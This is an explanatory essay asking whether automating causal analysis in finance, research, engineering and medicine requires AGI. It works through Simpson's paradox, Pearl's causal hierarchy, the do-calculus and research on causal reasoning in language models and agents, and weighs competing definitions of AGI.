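# Does automating causal analysis in finance, research, engineering and medicine require artificial general intelligence?

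## What the claim says and the terms it rests on

Causal analysis means finding out why something happened, or what would happen if someone acted differently. Several professions depend on it. An investment analyst wants to know whether a factor (a measurable trait of a company's shares, such as a low price relative to its assets) causes higher returns or is only correlated with them. A policy researcher has to judge whether a job-training program raised employment or whether employment was rising anyway. When an online payment system fails and sets off two hundred alarms, an engineer has to find the fault that started it. A physician needs to know whether a drug will help a particular patient, which is harder to determine than whether it helps patients on average.

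Some people believe that machines cannot take over causal analysis in finance, research, engineering and medicine until artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people on most or all cognitive tasks. The belief has some intuitive appeal because causal questions draw on knowledge of how the world works, and it is hard to say in advance which knowledge will be needed. Someone studying a drug, for example, may need to know about insurance rules, because those rules affect who gets the drug. Whether the belief is true depends on how much of the work it covers and on what counts as AGI, and people who hold it seldom specify either.

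### What the work consists of

Calculation is a small part of causal analysis. *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (Hernán, Hsu and Healy, 2018) gives the example of whether starting a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, reduces the risk of stroke in women of a certain kind. An analyst first has to specify which women, when they start the drug, what the alternative is, and how many years the study covers. The analyst then makes assumptions about what affects what, for instance that doctors prescribe statins more readily to women with high blood pressure, which itself raises the risk of stroke. The study design follows from those assumptions. At Harvard Medical School, Hernán and colleagues teach students to write down the randomized experiment they would run if they could, and then to look for a database in which they can imitate it. The analyst estimates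 the effect only after these steps, and then checks the result, for instance by asking whether some unrecorded difference between the two groups of women could account for all of it. The last step is a recommendation, which also has to take into account side effects, costs and what the patient wants.

"Higher-level causal analysis" means this whole sequence, from posing the question to recommending an action. Computers took over the estimating long ago, so the dispute is about the other steps.

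### One table, two answers

One invented example illustrates most of the terms. A hospital has records of 2,000 patients with the same disease, half of whom took a drug.

| | Recovered, with the drug | Recovered, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 180 of 200 (90%) | 640 of 800 (80%) |
| Severe cases | 400 of 800 (50%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| All cases | 580 of 1,000 (58%) | 720 of 1,000 (72%) |

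The drug looks harmful in the bottom row, but in each row above it, the drug raises the recovery rate by ten percentage points. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. It occurs because doctors gave the drug mostly to severely ill patients, who recover less often regardless of treatment.

A question about *association* is about which things tend to occur together. For example, treated patients recover 58% of the time and untreated patients 72% of the time. An administrator can use those rates unadjusted to estimate how many beds will be free next month.

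The hospital's medical staff have a different question: how many patients would recover if they gave everyone the drug, and how many if they gave it to no one? That is a question about *intervention*, about what happens if we act. To answer it they have to deal with severity, which is a *confounder*: a common cause of two things that makes them move together even if neither affects the other. Severity influences who gets the drug, and it also influences who recovers. The usual remedy is to take the recovery rate within each severity group and weight it by that group's share of all patients, which here is one half:

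- drug for everyone: ½ × 90% + ½ × 50% = 70%
- drug for no one: ½ × 80% + ½ × 40% = 60%

In symbols, P(recovery | do(drug)) = Σₛ P(recovery | drug, s) · P(s), where *s* is the level of severity and "do(drug)" means that people are given the drug, rather than observed to have taken it. By this calculation, the drug raises the recovery rate by ten percentage points.

The calculation depends on assumptions about which variables affect which, and these are not in the table. A *causal graph* shows them by drawing an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. Here, arrows run from severity to drug, from severity to recovery, and from drug to recovery. The missing arrows matter as much as these three, because leaving them out assumes that nothing else, such as wealth or age, influences both who takes the drug and who recovers. *Identification* is the argument that the records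 and these assumptions together are enough to determine the effect. *Estimation* is computing the size of the effect, with its uncertainty, from a finite sample. For 2,000 patients, the benefit is ten points, with a 95% interval from roughly 5 to 15. More patients would narrow that interval but would not correct the error caused by wrongly leaving out an arrow.

The same table could also have come from a hospital where doctors assigned the drug by tossing a coin and "severe" described each patient's condition a week into treatment. In that case, 800 of the 1,000 patients who took the drug became severely ill, compared with 200 of the 1,000 who didn't. The drug does harm by making patients severely ill, so severity is no longer a confounder, and adjusting for it hides that harm. The bottom row now shows the drug's actual effect, which is to lower recovery from 72% to 58%, and the hospital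 should stop using it. Because the same figures can support opposite advice, somebody has to know when the nurses recorded severity to decide which advice is right.

Medical researchers have run into this problem in real data. Birthweight is associated with both smoking in pregnancy and infant death, so an automatic procedure will tend to adjust for it. But smoking lowers birthweight. Hernán and colleagues recount that, among low-birthweight babies, those whose mothers smoked die less often than those whose mothers did not, so a careless analysis can make smoking appear to protect them.

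A *counterfactual* question asks what would have happened had we acted otherwise, often in a single case that is already over. In the original story, we might ask whether a severely ill patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it. Suppose that of every 100 severe patients, 40 recover with or without the drug, 10 recover only with it, and 50 never recover. Or suppose that 50 recover only with the drug, 40 recover only without it, and 10 never recover. In both cases, 50% recover with the drug and 40% without it, so even a perfect randomized trial could not distinguish between them. Yet the chance that this patient needed the drug to recover is 20% in the first case and 100% in the second.

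Settling the matter takes a *structural causal model*: a causal graph plus equations for how each variable comes about, including how unrecorded differences between patients enter. From such a model one can compute the result of any intervention, and the answer for an individual too. The computer scientist Judea Pearl ranks association, intervention and counterfactual as three levels, on the ground that data sufficient for one level generally leave the next one open. (Usage varies. Hernán and colleagues apply "counterfactual prediction" to what-if questions about whole populations as well.)

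People in these professions ask questions at all three levels. Investment analysts and policy researchers mostly want to know about interventions. An engineer tracing a failure asks a counterfactual question, such as whether the system would have stayed up if a particular component had not failed.

### Two claims that run in opposite directions

A popular claim holds that AGI needs causal reasoning, which is the reverse of the claim at issue here. In *The next artificial intelligence frontier*, Albergotti (2023) quotes Darko Matovski, head of the London firm causaLens, calling causal AI "just a building block towards AGI". The World Economic Forum's 2024 opinion piece *Causal AI* argues that larger language models will not reach AGI without some added capacity to reason about cause and effect. Hernán and colleagues similarly end their article by remarking that no AI will deserve the name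 without causal inference.

The claim under examination is that automating causal analysis requires AGI. Evidence for the popular claim, that AGI requires causal reasoning, does not support it, because that could be true even if causal analysis needed nothing like AGI. Similarly, a decathlete has to be able to throw a javelin, but many people who throw javelins well could not finish a decathlon.

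People who make the popular claim also supply evidence against its converse. Matovski told Albergotti that a Fortune 100 company was running its entire supply chain through causaLens software, and that an American asset manager had saved $240 million by learning which wavering customers to call and which to leave alone. Nobody in 2023 would have mistaken those tools for AGI. But Matovski also said that a person tells the model a supplier's capacity, and that an expert on a machine can add a type of failure that has never occurred in the data. Since the software did the computing and people supplied much of the causal knowledge, these examples are evidence against the claim that the computing requires AGI, but not against the claim that supplying the knowledge does.

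No scholarly work seems to state in full the claim that automating causal analysis requires AGI. The nearest wording comes from FallenApple, a member of an online physics forum, in *What are the Limitations of Machine Learning in Causal Analysis?* FallenApple reasoned that causality is mostly a matter of judgment and subject knowledge, and asked whether an algorithm would therefore need "human level intelligence and intuition to be able to do proper causal analysis". One person replied that causal analysis instead requires an agent that can get experiments performed, and that given such an agent, "there are no limits". These remarks are informal, but they show a real disagreement over whether automation is held back by a lack of intelligence or a lack of access to experiments.

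The nearest scholarly argument, by Hernán and colleagues, is often read as claiming more than it does. They write that prediction is a natural candidate for automation because it needs only a large dataset of inputs and outputs, an algorithm that maps one to the other, and a metric for how well the mapping works. Causal analysis of observational data lacks that metric. No one can observe what would have happened to the untreated patients under treatment, so there is nothing to score an algorithm's answers against in order to improve them. Students in their course compete to build the best predictive model, but a similar contest in causal inference is impossible because often nothing in the existing data shows which team came closest to the truth. Expert knowledge of the causal structure has to make up for the missing metric.

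The claim has an exception. A program that learns the game of Go can work out what would have happened under a different move, because it has the full rules and can play any number of further games. Self-driving cars come close to this situation because they are governed by physical laws. Finding the dose of epoetin (a drug for anemia) that keeps kidney patients alive longest is different, because nobody knows all the molecular and social factors at work, and trial and error on patients is out of the question. By that reasoning, some engineering problems should be automated well before medicine is, without general intelligence.

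The article shows that causal analysis in complex systems needs causal knowledge from outside the data. In 2018 that meant knowledge from a human expert, and the article's warnings concern an algorithm "devoid of causal expert knowledge". A language model trained on most of the medical literature may have some of that knowledge. Concluding that the analysis needs AGI requires the further premise that only a general intelligence could hold and apply such knowledge, and Hernán and colleagues do not argue for that premise.

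Two similar positions are easily confused with the claim. Inverted Passion's *What domains will be the last ones to get automated from AI?* argues that how late AI reaches a field depends on its causal complexity (measured by the number of confounding influences on an outcome), how easily answers can be checked, and how much money there is to be made. On this view, causal complexity delays automation but does not make AGI a requirement. CFA Institute's *Keynesian Folly* (2026), from a professional body for investment analysts, is subtitled "Why AI Will Never Fully Automate Finance". If the subtitle is right, even AGI would not be enough to fully automate finance.

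### How the definition of AGI changes the claim

If a task requires AGI, no system short of AGI can do it. Testing the claim therefore means establishing whether a system succeeds at causal analysis and whether it falls short of AGI. The second depends on how AGI is defined, and the number of definitions has grown. Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 article on military technology. Shane Legg coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's article, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper that proposes another way of measuring AGI.

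OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". Under that definition, the claim means that no machine will do causal analysis until machines outperform people at most paid work. Most paid work has little to do with study design, and it is not clear why a system that evaluates drugs would have to be good at sales, bookkeeping or nursing. A system that did causal analysis successfully in one profession but was no use in most others would refute this version of the claim.

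*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) separates how well a system performs from how wide a range of tasks it covers, which the charter treats as one thing. It defines "Competent AGI" as a system that performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and that can learn new skills and ask for help when it needs it. The paper rates narrow systems on a separate scale. AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, is at the top level, "superhuman", because it outperforms the world's best scientists at that single task. In these terms, the claim is that causal analysis cannot be narrow in the way protein folding is, which is debatable.

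Morris and colleagues guess that a very strong narrow system could possibly take the lead in work such as scientific discovery, with people guiding it and doing some of the sub-tasks. For full autonomy they list only general systems. This is an untested prediction, made in 2023, about how people will come to use AI, but it suggests that a defender of the claim might concede that narrow tools may well lead an analysis as long as someone guides them.

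*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental skills are at least as broad and deep as those of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten areas taken from the psychology of intelligence testing and gives each 10% of the total, with AGI set at 100%. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, scored 57%. It got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, 7 out of 10 for solving unfamiliar problems, and 0 for storing new long-term memories.

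Taken literally, the claim is false under this definition. One percentage point depends on keeping a musical beat and another on judging music. A system with no sense of rhythm therefore scores at most 99% and is not AGI, but epidemiologists don't need rhythm to analyze causes. A more charitable reading is that causal analysis requires particular abilities on the list. Long-term memory is a plausible candidate, since an engineer who forgot every previous outage would do the job poorly. Reasoning about unfamiliar problems is another. This version is worth testing, but needing two or three specific abilities is a much weaker requirement than needing general intelligence.

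Meeting the definition also does not guarantee that a system can automate causal analysis. Hendrycks and colleagues say that they measure the abilities of an educated individual, exclude specialized professional know-how, and do not offer a direct predictor of automation. A system could score 100% and, like most well-educated adults, still not know how to analyze a clinical database. It might also be unable to work unsupervised. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions, points out that the Hendrycks definition excludes autonomous agency.

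The economics paper *what will remain for people to do* sets a higher bar for AGI than OpenAI does, defining it as machines able to do all economically useful tasks more productively than people. Causal analysis is such a task, so AGI in this sense includes it. The converse does not follow, since a machine might do causal analysis but be unable to fix a roof. But if causal analysis is defined broadly enough to include every professional judgment about what to do next, automating it is nearly the same as automating professional work. The claim that one has to wait for the other is then close to circular, and no experiment could test it.

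Announcements that AGI is already here cause a related problem. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman spoke of "the AGI era". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the meaning of the term "has slipped". If Huang is right, the claim no longer rules anything out, because anything the newest models can do counts as done by AGI.

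When a broad language model carries out a causal analysis well, this is ambiguous evidence against the claim that such work requires artificial general intelligence, because a defender of the claim can always reply that the model succeeded because of its breadth. Success by a purpose-built program that can only find faults in payment systems is clearer evidence.

### Problems that were supposed to need general intelligence

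Computer scientists informally call a problem *AI-complete* if they think only a system with general intelligence could solve it. Fanya Montalvo coined the term by analogy with NP-complete, a label from the theory of computation for problems so connected that a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all the rest. Erik Mueller applied the new term to daydreaming in his 1987 doctoral thesis, with the similar idea that solving one problem in AI would solve the others. The analogy is loose because the connection between NP-complete problems has been proved, while most problems that people call AI-complete have no formal statement from which a proof could start. Calling a problem AI-complete is therefore an opinion about its difficulty.

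Opinions about which tasks require general intelligence have a mixed record. Computer vision used to be a standard example, along with understanding and translating natural language. Google then built an algorithm that diagnoses diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina and can do nothing else. It learned from more than 120,000 images classified by 54 ophthalmologists. People also routinely used purpose-built translation programs years before chatbots.

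A defender of the label can answer that "vision" never meant just reading retinal images, and the defender has a point. GPT-5 earned only 4 of the 10 points for visual processing in the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, although machines had been doing useful visual work for years. General vision was still unsolved after machines could do many of the particular jobs that people had thought depended on it. Something similar could happen with causal analysis, because a hospital or a trading firm needs answers to a fairly limited range of questions and doesn't need a machine that can explain anything.

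But the precedent is an imperfect guide to causal analysis. The retina program learned from the verdicts of 54 specialists, and observational causal questions usually lack such answers to learn from. Also, a large part of an engineer's work during an outage is coping with unexpected circumstances in the real world, which is on the old list of AI-complete problems.

### A step, an analysis or a job

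How much of the work the claim covers matters as much as the definition of AGI. The claim could be that a single *step* of causal analysis needs AGI. This is plainly false for estimation, so the step worth testing is stating the assumptions, which means drawing the causal graph. People are not reliably good at this either. *DoWhy* (2021), a paper on a widely used software library for causal inference, reports that experts in a field often struggle to say which factors belong in the graph, that they sometimes confuse correlation with causation, and that in the hardest cases nobody understands the system well enough. A fair test would compare a machine with these experts, not with a flawless graph. The claim about this step fails if a system short of AGI, given a question and a description of the data, states assumptions that lead to correct effect estimates about as often as the experts' assumptions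 do. The system would also have to abstain, or decline to answer, when the data and assumptions do not support an answer, because a program that always draws some graph will sometimes be right by luck.

A *whole analysis* runs from a question in ordinary words to a recommendation. *Causal-Copilot* (2025) describes an agent, meaning a language model run in a loop with tools, that is meant to automate the "full pipeline". The pipeline includes finding a causal graph in the data, choosing and tuning the statistical method, estimating effects and interpreting the result. This covers much of the analysis, but it starts with a table of data, after someone has decided what to collect and why. To refute the claim at this level, a system short of AGI would have to take up questions it had not seen before, choose the design itself, and reach the right recommendation about as often as a competent professional,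 without human help. Checking that requires cases where independent evidence shows whether the recommendation was right, such as a later randomized trial or a repair that either restores the payment system or fails to.

A *job* includes more than analysis. Somebody has to notice that management is asking the wrong question, persuade another department to release its data, and answer for the decision afterwards. An essay in the Taipei Times (2026) compares discovery to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link, citing the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986 because a rubber seal failed in the cold. On this view, AI may greatly speed up early medical research and still deliver no treatment if clinical trials, manufacturing or regulatory approval stall. Applied to whole jobs, the claim would fail if an employer gave an analyst's or a diagnostician's entire role to a system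 short of AGI and the results stayed good over time.

The absence of such a case would prove little, however. A hospital may keep its diagnosticians because the law requires a licensed physician, and a fund may keep its analysts because clients want a person to call. Morris and colleagues define AGI by what a system can do, whether or not anyone has deployed it, because legal and social hurdles can prevent the use of a capable system. A system's failure to complete a whole analysis also doesn't establish that it needed AGI, since it may have lacked the hospital's records or permission to run an experiment.

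## What mathematics says about getting causes from data

Different causal mechanisms can produce exactly the same data, as with the hospital's table. When they do, no amount of intelligence will reveal from the data alone which mechanism is at work, so an analyst who cannot run an experiment may be unable to find out. There are theorems about when this happens and what extra information gets around it.

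### Two lights and a hidden coin

Suppose a sealed box has two lights, X and Y. Once a minute the lights reset, and each comes up on (1) or off (0). The box has one of two designs. In the *copying* design, a fair coin inside the box sets X, and Y copies X. In the *hidden-coin* design, the coin sets both lights, and neither light affects the other.

| | Copying design | Hidden-coin design |
|---|---|---|
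| What sets X | the coin | the coin |
| What sets Y | X | the coin |
| How often both lights are on | 50% | 50% |
| How often both lights are off | 50% | 50% |
| How often Y is on when someone forces X on | 100% | 50% |

Whichever design the box has, the lights agree every time for someone who only watches. If someone switches X on by hand, the result depends on the design.

The *do-operator* is the notation for setting a variable from outside the system. Working out the effect of do(X = 1) means replacing the model's equation for X with X = 1 and leaving the other equations alone. In the copying design, the equation for Y is Y = X, so Y comes on. In the hidden-coin design, it is Y = coin, so Y comes on half the time. P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is therefore 1 in the copying design and 0.5 in the hidden-coin design, although P(Y = 1 | X = 1) is 1 in both.

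Watching for even a billion minutes would not settle which box it is, but switching X on by hand in each of ten minutes nearly would. In the hidden-coin box, the probability that Y comes on all ten times is only 1 in 1,024.

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, prove that almost every causal system is like the box. Their causal hierarchy theorem concerns structural causal models, whose equations determine the answer to every question at Pearl's three levels. They call these levels layer 1 (association), layer 2 (intervention) and layer 3 (counterfactuals).

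Write M ~ᵢ M′ if two models with the same observed variables agree on every statement at layer *i*. For the true model M*, a higher layer *j* "collapses" to a lower layer *i* if, for every model M,

M* ~ᵢ M implies M* ~ⱼ M.

If layer *j* collapsed to layer *i*, complete data from layer *i* would answer every question at layer *j*. The theorem is that the models in which any collapse occurs form a set of measure zero. Less formally, a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models would have zero probability of containing a collapse.

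The result is stronger for the step from association to intervention, because it has no exceptions. For every model, there is another model that produces the same observations but responds differently to some intervention. One way to build the second model is to have a single hidden variable drive everything, as in the hidden-coin box. The result for the step from intervention to counterfactual has rare exceptions, for instance when the relationships are fully deterministic.

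The problem remains when there are more variables. Bareinboim and colleagues describe two systems with three variables each. In the first, a signal passes from X to Z to Y, with some chance of flipping at each step. In the second, it passes from Y to Z to X. Both systems produce the same combinations of values with the same frequencies, and in both, X gives no further information about Y once Z is known. Yet if the signal flips 10% of the time at each step, when X is forced to 1, Y equals 1 in 82% of cases in the first system and 50% in the second.

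Bareinboim and colleagues point out that Pearl's hierarchy is separate from the familiar hierarchies of computational difficulty. No amount of computing time, memory or data will get a reasoner who can express only layer-1 facts to layer 2. An artificial general intelligence watching the lights would know as little about the design as a child would. So the theorem can't show that causal analysis requires AGI, because AGI, human experts and simple programs all need something besides observations to reach layer 2.

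### What a program can do with a causal graph

Analysts usually supply a causal graph without the equations that would complete the model. They then have to determine whether the graph allows them to rewrite P(y | do(x)) using only probabilities that appear in the data.

The simplest case uses the *back-door criterion*. A back-door path is any route between X and Y, whatever the direction of its arrows, that starts with an arrow pointing into X. In the hospital example, the route from drug back to severity and on to recovery is one. A set of variables Z satisfies the criterion if X affects none of them and together they block every back-door path. In that case

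P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) · P(z),

which is the weighting by severity that gave the drug's true effect. Severity measured a week into treatment fails the criterion because the drug affects it. The rules for blocking are mechanical too. Adjusting for a variable blocks a path that runs through it, except where two arrows on the path meet head to head. There the path is already blocked, and adjusting for the variable at the meeting point opens it. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, compares choosing Z to a puzzle about roadblocks, which a simple algorithm can solve.

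Sometimes no recorded variable blocks the back door and the effect is still recoverable. The standard illustration is smoking and cancer. Suppose a gene that nobody has measured makes people both more likely to smoke and more likely to get cancer, that smoking causes cancer only through tar in the lungs, and that the gene has no direct effect on tar. The effect of smoking on tar is then unconfounded, so the analyst can read it straight from the data as P(tar | smoking). The effect of tar on cancer is confounded, because a back-door path runs from tar to smoking to the gene to cancer, but adjusting for smoking blocks that path. Chaining the two effects together gives

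P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(m | x) Σ_x′ P(y | m, x′) · P(x′),

where *m* is the amount of tar and *x′* runs over smokers and non-smokers. Pearl told Mackenzie (2023), in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, that formulas like this one may look strange to statisticians. A program has no trouble producing them.

The general method is the *do-calculus*, three rules for rewriting expressions that contain "do". The rules let an analyst add or drop an observation, replace an intervention with an observation, or add or drop an intervention. Each rule applies only if the graph meets a condition that a program can check. The rules are complete, meaning that if the graph and observational data determine an effect, some sequence of them produces a formula without "do". *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2008) gives algorithms that find the formula or report failure,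 for both interventions and counterfactual questions.

Because the algorithm is complete, a report of failure means that no method could find the effect from those assumptions and those data. If the graph for the two lights allows both an arrow from X to Y and a hidden common cause, the algorithm correctly abstains. If the analyst rules out the hidden cause, it returns P(y | x). Bareinboim (2025) describes this as an engine that takes a question, a model and some datasets, and returns whether the question can be answered from them. The DoWhy software library includes an identification step of this kind.

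Identification therefore needs no general intelligence once somebody has supplied a graph. But completeness applies only when the graph is the sole assumption. An analyst who also assumes, for example, that all effects are linear can sometimes identify effects that the algorithm cannot. The algorithm also does not check the graph, so a program given the wrong one will compute the wrong effect without warning. In the three-variable case where Z affects X and Y, and X affects Y, Pearl notes that the graph has no testable consequences, so whether the answer is correct depends entirely on the graph's assumptions.

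### Pearl's argument about machines that only observe

In 2018 Pearl used the hierarchy to argue that machine learning had reached a limit. Learning systems adjust their parameters to fit a stream of data. But a shop can't tell from past sales records alone what would happen if it doubled its price, because earlier price rises happened under particular conditions and customers may react differently this time. Pearl wrote that however well a system fits the data, it remains at the level of association if it optimizes some property of the data while "making no reference to the world outside the data". He concluded that such a system could not be the basis for human-level AI.

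*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) applies this argument to virtually all current language models, calling them "provably restricted to Level 1 inference". But the mathematical result, as Fokoué states it a few lines earlier, is that a system cannot compute the effects of interventions "without supplementary causal knowledge", so the proof covers language models only if their training text contains no such knowledge.

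Text contains some layer-2 facts, which describe what happens when someone intervenes. For example, a medical journal may report that patients randomly assigned to a drug lived longer than those assigned to a placebo. That is still a layer-2 fact when a machine reads it. For the sealed box, the equivalent would be a note from someone who had switched X on by hand and recorded what Y did.

Pearl came to share this view after trying ChatGPT. In one test, two riflemen in a firing squad shoot on a captain's signal, and ChatGPT had to say whether the prisoner would be alive if the first rifleman had held fire. After some prompting, it correctly explained that the second rifleman's shot would still have killed the prisoner. Pearl told Mackenzie that the restrictions of the ladder "do not hold anymore because the data is text", since text may contain information about interventions and counterfactuals.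 The hierarchy theorem is still true, but it assumes purely observational data, which is not what language models learn from.

Pearl kept a narrower objection, that ChatGPT had no causal model of its own into which it could fit new knowledge. Someone who moved from firing squads to a problem about inoculations with the same structure would therefore have to prompt it again from scratch. The blog post *scaling wont get you to agi* (2026) quotes a social media summary according to which Pearl still thinks larger language models will not become AGI. The reason given in the summary is that the models receive doctors' interpretations rather than hospitals' raw data. This is secondhand evidence of Pearl's view, but if the summary is accurate, the objection hardly counts against using language models to draw causal graphs, because doctors' interpretations contain much of the causal knowledge.

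### Causal parrots

Zečević, Willig and colleagues develop the objection most fully in *Causal Parrots* (2023). They accept that language models often answer causal questions correctly and try to explain how this is possible given the hierarchy theorem. Their explanation, which they call a "loop hole", is that the data can contain the causal assumptions the theorem requires. For example, a physicist can infer from measurements at many altitudes that going higher lowers the temperature, but a language model can get the same fact from Wikipedia without seeing any measurements.

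The paper formalizes this with a *meta* structural causal model, in which ordinary observations are enough to answer questions about interventions in another model. For example, one study found a correlation of 0.79 between countries' chocolate consumption and their number of Nobel laureates per head. A plausible explanation is that national wealth raises both. A causal graph of this explanation has arrows from wealth to chocolate and from wealth to prizes, but none between chocolate and prizes. If a second model includes this graph as a variable, anyone who observes that variable, or reads a sentence describing the graph, can tell that feeding people more chocolate will not produce more laureates.

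From this, Zečević and colleagues conjecture that whenever a language model gives the right causal answer, it does so because the fact appeared in its training text and repeating it minimized the training error. The model would then be reciting causal facts like a parrot. A proof would have to identify the process that put those facts into the training text and show that they were the best answers by the training measure. Zečević and colleagues consider both "arguably infeasible or at least fiendishly difficult to validate".

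Zečević and colleagues could only test whether models give the right answers, and the results are now mainly of historical interest. On 20 questions such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C, the older models GPT-3, Luminous and OPT got 45%, 50% and 20% right, while GPT-4 got them all right. Zečević and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 had trained on an earlier version of their paper, which included the questions. However, GPT-4 also correctly answered all six questions about chains of invented things called "Quab", "Blaong" and "Wahrg", and they raise no such suspicion about that set. GPT-4 could not have memorized causal facts about Quabs, because nobody had written any down. The questions supplied the premises, so they tested whether a model could follow an argument, not whether it could discover a cause. Still, a strict version of the conjecture, in which every right answer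 is a remembered fact, does not explain this result. A looser version, in which the model has picked up patterns of causal argument and applies them to new material, does explain it, but that is close to what people mean by learning to reason.

Whether a model knows causal facts or only recites them also matters less for automation than for philosophy. Zečević and colleagues themselves say that a model counts as causal with respect to a question if it answers with the right fact, wherever the fact came from. Most epidemiologists, too, know from reading that high blood pressure raises the risk of stroke. A system that reliably recalls such facts can draw the arrows in the causal diagram that an identification algorithm needs. The objection that models only parrot text still matters where the text is wrong, since a model learns false statements along with true ones, and where the causal relationship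 is too new for anyone to have written about it.

### Learning from text how to experiment

A system can't recall a causal relationship that is new, but an experiment may help it find one. Pearl told Mackenzie that reinforcement learning, in which a system acts and learns from the results, gets a machine to "level one and three-fourths". A chess program, for example, learns by playing that one move wins more often than another. But according to Pearl, without a causal model it can't infer anything about a move it has never tried or about the combined effect of two actions.

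Language models get most of their training by predicting text that other people wrote, without acting. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, asked whether a system could learn how to experiment this way, as a student might from a textbook of past experiments. They conclude that it can, provided that it can intervene afterwards. If it has learned to change each variable in turn and watch the others, doing so with unfamiliar variables will produce the causal information that its training lacked.

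They tested this with five variables, A to E, whose causal connections changed in every round. An expert program first intervened on each variable to find the connections, then used them to make a chosen variable as large as possible. The learner trained only by imitating recordings of the expert, in which D never affected E, even indirectly. The researchers then let the learner act for itself in rounds where changing D was the best way to raise E. It experimented, found the connection and earned close to the maximum reward. Observing without experimenting at test time was not enough to achieve this. The learner's choices matched the expert's better than they matched any of four simpler rules, two of which relied on correlations.

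In a harder version with ten variables, only five mattered in each round, and the learner received a cue indicating which five. It experimented only on those, even when that combination had never appeared in training.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained purely to predict the next word. It read descriptions of objects that differed in color, shape and texture. One of these features determined the reward, and the model could alter an object to find out which. Four worked examples in the prompt covered two of the three features. Chinchilla could then identify the third, but only when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

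These results contradict an earlier paper led by Willig, which concluded that language models would not generalize causally at all. They also counter Pearl's 2018 argument. Training text is full of people intervening, reporting what happened and explaining why, so it is not purely observational. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that such explanations could be the "reference to the world outside the data" that Pearl asked for. Nothing in these experiments resembled AGI, so experimenting on an unfamiliar causal system does not in itself require it.

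The systems were very small, though, and had no feedback loops. The researchers had already chosen the variables and the available actions, which can be a large part of the work in a real investigation. The learner also tried every variable before choosing, whereas a hospital looking for the best dose of a drug can't start by trying everything. The results therefore don't address Pearl's point about untried actions.

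### What robust behavior implies about causal knowledge

Some systems perform well without being given a causal model. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that, under certain conditions, such systems must have learned one.

In their setting, an agent makes a decision, such as whether to accept a bet, based on what it can observe. Someone then intervenes on the environment and tells the agent what the intervention was, but doesn't let it practice under the new conditions. The interventions are *local*, meaning that each replaces a variable's value with a function of that value, such as by fixing, shifting or reversing it. They also include random mixtures of such changes. The agent's *regret*, δ, is how far its average payoff falls short of the best possible.

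The first assumption is that the agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its payoff, as when a doctor estimates a patient's risk without treating the patient. The second is that the best decision depends on how the environment's variables are distributed, since otherwise the agent would have nothing to adapt to.

Given these, the main theorem is that for almost all such environments, anyone who knew the agent's optimal decisions under every mixture of local interventions could reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities for all the variables that influence the payoff. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the reconstruction is approximate. Its errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small, and it may miss some weak arrows. Conversely, a further theorem shows that one can compute good decisions for every such intervention from an accurate causal model.

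The box with two lights shows roughly why this works. Suppose the agent can buy a 75-cent ticket that pays a dollar if Y is on, and knows that X will be forced on with probability *p* and off otherwise. In the copying design, Y is on with probability *p*, so a good bettor starts buying when *p* passes 0.75. In the hidden-coin design, Y is on half the time regardless of X, so a good bettor never buys. Someone who saw only this bettor's choices could tell which design the box had. The proof by Richens and Everitt uses the same method. It varies the mixture of interventions to find the points where the best decision changes, then works out the model from those points.

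Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a certain treatment. To keep judging risks accurately without retraining, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. A medical AI would need equally good causal knowledge to do the same.

Richens and Everitt conclude that causal world models are "a necessary ingredient for robust and general AI". That supports the popular claim that AGI needs causal reasoning, but it doesn't show that causal reasoning needs AGI. The theorem requires an agent to be robust within only one environment, which can be tiny. In the simulations, the agent made a yes-or-no decision in worlds with two hidden variables, each with two possible values. A program that was robust in such a world would need a causal model of it but could be useless at everything else. The converse theorem counts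 against the need for AGI, because once a correct causal model is available, good decisions can be calculated for any payoff that depends on its variables.

The robustness requirement is also strict, because it covers local interventions on every variable in the environment. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that handles fewer changes to need less causal knowledge. The follow-up paper *General agents contain world models* (2025) similarly suggests that different capabilities require different degrees of causal knowledge. A tool that diagnoses faults in one company's servers would need less of it than an agent that could work anywhere.

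The theorem does not remove the limits set by the hierarchy either. If the training data do not determine the causal model, no agent can learn it from those data, and none can be robust in the sense the theorem requires.

### Where the assumptions come from

All of these results require someone to supply causal information from outside the observations. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) measures how much can be missing. It constructs a family of systems in which a description of fixed length answers every observational question, however many variables there are. Answering the interventional questions takes a description with a number of bits proportional to *n*² for *n* variables. Doubling the number of variables roughly quadruples what is missing, even with unlimited observations. These are worst cases, and counting bits doesn't measure how hard the information is to find. But the number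 of pairs of variables that an arrow in a causal graph could connect grows at the same rate, and 20 variables give 190 pairs.

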